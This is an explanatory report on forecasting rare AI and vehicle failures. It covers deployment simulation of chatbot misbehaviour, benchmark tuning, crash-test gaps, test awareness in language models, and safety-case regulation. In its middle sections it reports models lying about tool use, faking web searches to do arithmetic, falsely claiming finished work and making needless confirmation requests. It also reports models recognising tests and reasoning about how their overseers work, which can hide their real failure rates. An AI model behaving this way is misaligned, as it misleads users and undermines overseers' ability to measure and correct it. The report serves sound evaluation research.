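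To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. A developer can do this easily, but an outsider needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method similar to splitting that doesn't need an unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and devotes more of the budget to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards the failure.

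The wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. A tester who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned almost nothing about the risk from users who phrased the request differently.

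They also forecast the worst-query risk for unseen queries, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new versions of requests already in the test. The imagined deployment was also little more than twice the size of the test.

A precise estimate of how often a model misbehaves may not apply to the queries users send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from a second model's vocabulary. This let them compare models under identical conditions, but they warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

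### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation takes its queries from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
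3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

If graders flag 25 of 100,000 replies to replayed requests for harassment, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The developer doesn't need to reweight the results, because common and rare requests already appear in roughly their natural proportions. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

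Williams and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate and help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the use of tools. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, and use through other companies' software, so even a perfect forecast would cover only part of the model's use.

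OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of misbehavior rates. Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict if a rate would rise or fall, which is easier than predicting its size. They compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

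Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the challenging prompts. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the prompts could not predict any change. The simulation's lead was smaller when the smaller changes were included, with 20 of 27 cases correct against 16 for the challenging prompts.

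### The comparison with no change

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. On the main statistical test for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did not beat this assumption (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its errors were large. The table gives rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
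|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rows show why the method is useful. Lying about tools more than tripled, and a developer who assumed no change would have had no warning. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know before release which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

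Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. The April forecasts beat the challenging prompts, though correcting an error in the comparison weakened the evidence (*p* = 0.047). The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative.

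### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in the old model to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. The graders later found that it had risen to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

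To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations. Any difference between the rate in this replay and the real rate had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used the same model and environment but took its messages from conversations with GPT-5.2. Any difference between those two had to come from the conversations.

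The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replays ran on different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the developer can make this diagnosis only after release, once there are conversations with the new model. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replay was realistic.

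The audit in step 3 did better. Williams and colleagues ran it on a replay of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the model's release, when nobody was tracking that behaviour. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would notice something rarer or better hidden.

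### The smallest rate the method can detect

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times and that at most ten new kinds existed, they calculated that a new kind could be as common as 0.00286% and still escape notice. Misbehaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

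A rate of 0.00286% is 28,600 cases a day in a service that gives a billion replies a day, or 2,860 in one that gives 100 million. A slightly less common behavior could therefore happen thousands of times a day, and the audit would be unlikely to find it. The true threshold could be higher, because the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times is based mainly on the one success with calculator hacking.

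When graders know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, OpenAI estimates that its experiments can detect rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, that rate would still mean 5,000 cases daily. To detect rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet shown that this works for deployment simulation.

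### Tests on public chat data

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 write new final replies to 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

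*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Despite these errors, an outsider could tell roughly which problems were frequent, because the real rates ranged from very high to about 1 in 100,000. WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although those conversations were originally with much older models.

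Prediction errors for the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, which include falsely claiming to have finished the work, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so there were few situations where such failures could arise. Outsiders normally can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made the estimates of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

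Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll say Petri's overall scores may instead largely reflect common faults such as making things up. If so, neither ranking provides much information about rare and serious failures.

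### Replaying work that uses tools

A developer can safely regenerate a chatbot's reply because it is text. An agent may edit files, run programs and send messages, and letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

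At first the invented responses were unconvincing. Another model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model could not tell the two apart. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

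Both checks cover the last turn of a task whose earlier steps came from the old model. If the new model would have taken a different approach an hour earlier, the replay misses the situation that approach would have led to. The original conversation is also less useful to the simulator when the new model departs from it. OpenAI nevertheless used replays of GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content before it released GPT-5.5.

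### What each method assumes about future users

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries, but in much greater numbers, and that the highest scores continue along a straight line. Deployment simulation doesn't require the straight-line assumption, but it assumes that people will send the new model much the same messages as they recently sent the old one. Both assumptions about future messages may be reasonable for the month after a minor update to a chatbot. A developer could combine the methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from the highest. That would extend the forecast to rarer behaviour, but it would still depend on future users resembling past ones.

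Attackers are the clearest exception because they change their queries in response to what the model does. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 can send it 10,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Old conversations also can't contain the attacks that people will invent for the new model's weaknesses.

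New uses cause a similar problem, even when no one intends harm. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one couldn't, people will make requests that don't appear in any past conversation. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

Both methods forecast single replies, so they also largely leave out long agent tasks. Even if a model did something harmful in only 1 of every 100,000 steps, independently each time, a task of 500 steps would go wrong about 0.5% of the time. In practice, steps are not independent, because an early mistake can lead the agent into situations where further mistakes are more likely. Forecasting whole tasks would require simulating the user and the tools from start to finish. In early experiments with chat, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns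 did not noticeably improve their estimates.

For most of the 20 categories, a developer can tolerate a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two. Forecasts of a single catastrophic act, such as an agent destroying a hospital's records, must meet a much higher standard. If such an act occurred once in 10 million replies, a replay of a million would probably miss it. The extrapolation could in principle estimate the risk of failures that rare, but Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Importance sampling would need fewer replies, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it works by making the model fail many times, which may itself be dangerous when the failures are severe.

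## When a fixed test stops measuring what it should

A test course often stays the same for years so that testers can compare one system with the next, whereas replayed conversations change as users change. Its scores can keep rising while becoming worse evidence about real use. Developers tune their systems to the known cases, and the course may leave out something that matters. Scores also cluster at the maximum, and a language model may detect the test and behave differently.

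### Tuning to the known cases

Crash tests show how manufacturers tune a product to a fixed test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars sold in America, introduced its small overlap front test. The outer 25% of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as if the corner had struck a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

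IIHS next took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The passenger-side test pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and the door opened.

The manufacturers weren't cheating, since IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that was quicker, because every car has a driver. Some asymmetry is also natural, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. But the RAV4 did about equally well on both sides in an older test in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides, whereas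 only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

The driver-side changes were still worth making. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of cars rated good are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The effect is probably larger in small overlap crashes, which the crash databases don't identify separately.

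A tester can check whether a system has been tuned to the test by changing a detail that should make little difference and seeing whether the score falls. Inspecting the design may not be enough. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides with its bumper covers off, but its crash-test result on the passenger's side was only marginal.

A developer can tune a language model to a test by training it on similar material. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so the company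 could have trained it on similar puzzles.

Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement from the previous model, Opus 4.8, to Opus 5. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, but the results don't show what data Anthropic used. The two benchmarks may also measure somewhat different skills.

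An earlier experiment with Duke University is easier to interpret, although the tuning there was in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness written by hand for one known game environment, but zero in an unfamiliar environment.

### A dimension the test leaves out

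A test can also mislead because its designers held constant something they didn't think was important. The dummies in IIHS's standard pedestrian test wear black shirts and blue trousers, but Kidd and Spivey (2025) changed the clothes in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*.

Kidd and Spivey tested three small SUVs from 2023 that brake automatically if they detect a pedestrian in their path. Each SUV approached a crosswalk at 25 mph in the dark while an adult dummy crossed. The dummy wore one of four outfits and crossed from either side under one of three levels of road lighting, which made 24 conditions with low beams. In two more conditions, the dummy wore black and the SUV used high beams. They ran each condition up to three times, stopping early if two runs in a row showed a clear success or almost no braking.

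The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, but the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. The table gives the average speed reduction on low beams for the Honda and the Mazda, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and road lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
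|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a placement that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate pieces instead of a human shape. The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, so the result may not apply to real work clothes.

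Before this study, IIHS had rated the Honda "advanced" at avoiding pedestrians at night. Clothing can't fully explain the difference between that rating and the study's results, because on low beams without road lighting, the Honda also failed to slow for a dummy in plain black, which is close to the standard outfit.

Changing one factor at a time would have missed some of this. Switching from black to white clothes without road lighting made no difference to the Honda, and adding 10 lux of lighting while keeping the black clothes made it slow by only 9%. With both changes, it slowed by 95%.

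Accident records can show testers that a test is missing something. IIHS found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, and its ratings now emphasise night-time performance. Records are less likely to reveal a problem with clothing, unless someone writes down what each victim was wearing. It is easier to vary a few apparently irrelevant features in every test, and Kidd and Spivey recommend varying clothing in this way. They also worry that the detailed standards for test dummies encourage manufacturers to design software around the dummy.

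### Scores at the ceiling

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard set-up.

The standard set-up gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

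With the adapter, the benchmark can barely distinguish between the strongest models.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two GPT-6.2 models are 15.4 points apart on the standard set-up and 1.8 points apart with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, maximum effort scored 98.6%, slightly below the 99.9% for the "high" setting. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so that difference may well be chance.

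The scoring formula also imposes a ceiling. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model used, squares the result, and caps it at 1. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that used 20 scores 25%, while models that used 10 and 5 both score 100%.

Full marks are the aim in a safety test, so it is easy to miss that the test can no longer distinguish safer systems from less safe ones. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases and one that fails once in 100,000 will both usually get full marks on a test of 100 cases.

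High benchmark scores can also hide weaknesses in ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A ceiling on scores is only one possible reason that a fixed test stops measuring what it should. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks of this kind. It also notes that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. To check for a ceiling, a tester can run each system several times. If the differences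 between systems are no larger than those between runs of the same system, the test can no longer rank them.

### A system that recognises the test

If a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test shows only how it behaves in tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by comparing real ChatGPT conversations with traditional evaluations, including exam questions, coding tasks and tests for scheming or cheating.

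| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2, given the whole transcript, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how its overseers work ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployment, the model answers messages from past conversations. All three of its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so by the first measure, GPT-5.2 would have classified at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests.

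That first measure shows what the model can infer when asked directly, not what it considers while doing a task. The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it flagged came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The other two measures have the opposite weakness, because they count only what the model writes in its reasoning. In a separate count of ordinary ChatGPT use, mentions of being in an evaluation fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may mention its suspicions less often.

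Williams and colleagues took their detection method from Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They found a much higher rate in traditional evaluations than in real use, which they report agrees with the earlier study.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can have a much lower failure rate in the test than in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the requests it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 95% of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9%, which is 19 times the measured rate. A longer test would not correct this error, because it would only estimate the 0.1% more precisely.

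A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. Williams and colleagues used automated monitors to judge from the model's reasoning whether this awareness had influenced its decisions, and found that it did so more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. A tester could get stronger evidence by running the same request with and without an obvious clue, such as the file name, and comparing how often the model misbehaves. If the rates differ, the original test was invalid, but if they don't, the model may still have been relying on some other clue.

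The test could also overstate the danger, because a model that treats a scenario as a game might break rules that it would follow with a real user.

### Hidden, randomised and fresh cases

A developer can't train on cases it has never seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisers report record scores only on hidden tasks. Testing a commercial model still exposes those tasks, because they must pass through its developer's computers. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it therefore requires providers to agree not to keep the data, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

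ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and hidden tasks. Public tasks are easier to train on, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the hidden set may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly every task in both sets, so this check is least useful when scores are near the maximum.

Hiding the test cases doesn't stop developers from tuning a system by trial and error. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a system to a hidden test of 100 cases, and every version has an 80% chance of passing each case. By luck, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, assuming their results are independent. If the developer reports only that score, it is inflated even though nobody saw the cases. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and a regulator could limit the number of attempts.

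Outsiders also find it harder to check hidden cases for mistakes. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch then had to rescore older models so people could compare them with new ones.

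Randomising the parameters makes it harder to tune a system to exact cases. Instead of 36 fixed cut-ins, a tester could draw 36 new combinations of gap and speed for each car. However, this varies only the features the tester has listed, so random gaps would not have revealed the problem with reflective clothing.

Randomisation also makes small changes harder to see. Suppose two versions of a system each pass 90% of cases in the long run. Testing each on its own random set of 100 cases will give scores that differ by four or more points about 40% of the time. Running both versions on the same new cases removes differences in difficulty between the sets, but the tester has to keep the old version working and test it again, which in a crash test means destroying another car of the old model.

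New scenarios can cover what the old test left out. IIHS introduced the small overlap test when nearly all cars already had good ratings in the 40% overlap test. At the time, small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars. IIHS later added a rating for the passenger's side, and The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the first 13 midsize cars tested mostly did well. A warning a year earlier may have prompted improvements, or midsize cars may have been better to begin with.

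Each change makes old and new results harder to compare. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the institute added a dummy in the back seat to the 40% overlap test in 2022, because protection there lagged behind the front. A good rating from 2021 therefore doesn't cover the protection of rear passengers, though a buyer comparing two used cars might not realise this. Scores on different versions of the ARC benchmark are also hard to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 70.3% on the third with the standard set-up. The model was the same, so the differences come from the tests.

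New tests for language models may not stay difficult for long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual ARC Prize contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that people can still invent tests that models haven't mastered, but that doing so now takes more ingenuity and people will sometimes misjudge what is difficult.

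Realistic prompts deal more directly with the problem of models recognising tests. To the model, simulated deployment looks much more like ordinary use than a traditional evaluation does, but real conversations change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain part of that variation. A developer who tests the old model on March's conversations and the new one on April's may therefore mistake a change in users for a change in the model. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this, but conversations old enough to allow long comparisons may no longer resemble current use.

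### Keeping a fixed core

A fixed set of cases is still the easiest way to notice that an update has broken something. If a new version repeatedly fails a case that the old one always passed, the developer knows where to start looking. Autoware's developers, for instance, could keep the roundabout encounter that once made the software get stuck and run it on every later version. Passing would show only that this fault hadn't returned in the same form, but the case would still be useful even if every later version passed it.

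A stable test also lets outsiders compare products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up for this reason after OpenAI published higher scores with its own settings. If each company chose its own settings, a better score might reflect better memory management instead of a better model. OpenAI replies that its settings are closer to what its customers use. Both points are sound, and ARC Prize now reports the two results separately. For a release decision, the result from the configuration that users will get is more relevant.

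Another advantage of fixed tests is that researchers can check them against what happens later. IIHS could estimate the 12% reduction in the risk of death because it had rated cars in the small overlap test for years and could match the ratings to crashes between 2012 and 2020. If the test had changed completely every year, researchers would have had far fewer cars and deaths to judge each version by.

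A tester can keep a fixed core of test cases and add new hidden cases for each release, but should report the two scores separately. Suppose a system passes all 900 core cases and 70 of 100 new ones. The combined score is 97%, which hides a 30% failure rate on the only cases its developer hadn't seen.

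## Deciding on release and widening use in stages

No practical amount of testing can rule out every rare failure, so developers need other evidence when deciding whether to release a system, such as design reviews, audits and plans for monitoring it in use. They can also release the system in stages and check the results of each stage before starting the next.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

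Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in one town in daylight, and claims they will crash at most 3 times per million miles. It might divide that claim into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can handle the usual encounters in this town | A passed test course | The course lacks an important encounter |
| In simulated local traffic, it crashes no more than 3 times per million miles | Importance sampling | The traffic model is wrong |
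| Its cameras detect people as well as the simulation assumes | Track and road tests | The tests leave out some kinds of clothing or light |
| A backup system stops the shuttle if the main software fails | Design review | Both systems depend on the same sensor |
| Staff will notice a serious fault and stop the fleet within a day | Audits and drills | Nobody reports the fault |

The passed course supports only the first row. It says almost nothing about the crash rate without the other four.

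If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim and the argument needs all five, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. The company that writes the safety case also wants to release the shuttle. A good reviewer therefore looks for evidence against each claim as well as checking the company's evidence.

Design evidence is harder to obtain for learned systems. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japanese officials raised concerns about driving systems that use a single AI model for the whole task, because it is hard to see how the model makes decisions or to find the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a system has to rely more on tests and monitoring.

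### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries in the UN's forum on vehicle rules voted for two identical sets of requirements for self-driving cars (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other, which applies to the United States, Canada and China, falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

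The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the vehicle's whole life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft of the 1998 version called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, validate the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its performance after release. UN News adds that test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

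The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. They don't include a standard course with a pass mark, so the manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios and argues that they are sufficient. A government approval authority or, under the 1998 agreement, a designated assessor reviews that argument. A European Union regulation on driverless vehicles similarly requires manufacturers to supplement tests with documentation because the systems are so complex.

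Assessors can also run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them base scenarios on the safety case and run them in simulation, including at or beyond the limits of the system's operating conditions. For example, if a manufacturer claims that its car will stop safely when fog becomes too thick, an assessor could simulate thick fog. After fifty passes, the chance of failure could still be as high as about 6%, but a single failure could show that the manufacturer's account of its system is unreliable.

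According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. Until countries fix this, two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence for the same requirement.

### The American plan for competency tests

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wants to rely more on tests. According to the abstract of its plan, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also intends to find measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency.

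Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to be able to determine this themselves. But a manufacturer that knows exactly what the test contains can tune its car to it. If NHTSA instead drew new cases at random for each test, the result would depend partly on luck. A car with a 99% chance of passing each of 36 cases would fail at least one about 30% of the time.

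The plan to track outcomes may prove more valuable than the tests, because it would let NHTSA check whether cars' competency scores predict their later crash rates.

None of this will happen soon. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* says that the plan is at the pre-rule stage and that NHTSA is unlikely to finish it under the current administration, although Morrison aims to. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards.

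For now, manufacturers decide most of what they test and how much of it they reveal. NHTSA (2025) proposed a program called AV STEP, which would have asked participating companies for independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

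### The voluntary code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* describes the code as voluntary and goal-based. The code calls for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and emphasises risk assessment and sound system design. The master remains responsible for the ship even when not on board.

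A goal-based code leaves shipbuilders and the authorities that approve their ships to choose much of the method, including which encounters to stage, how to score COLREGS compliance and what score is good enough. The MIT and Johns Hopkins scoring methods showed that the same manoeuvre can pass or fail depending on these choices.

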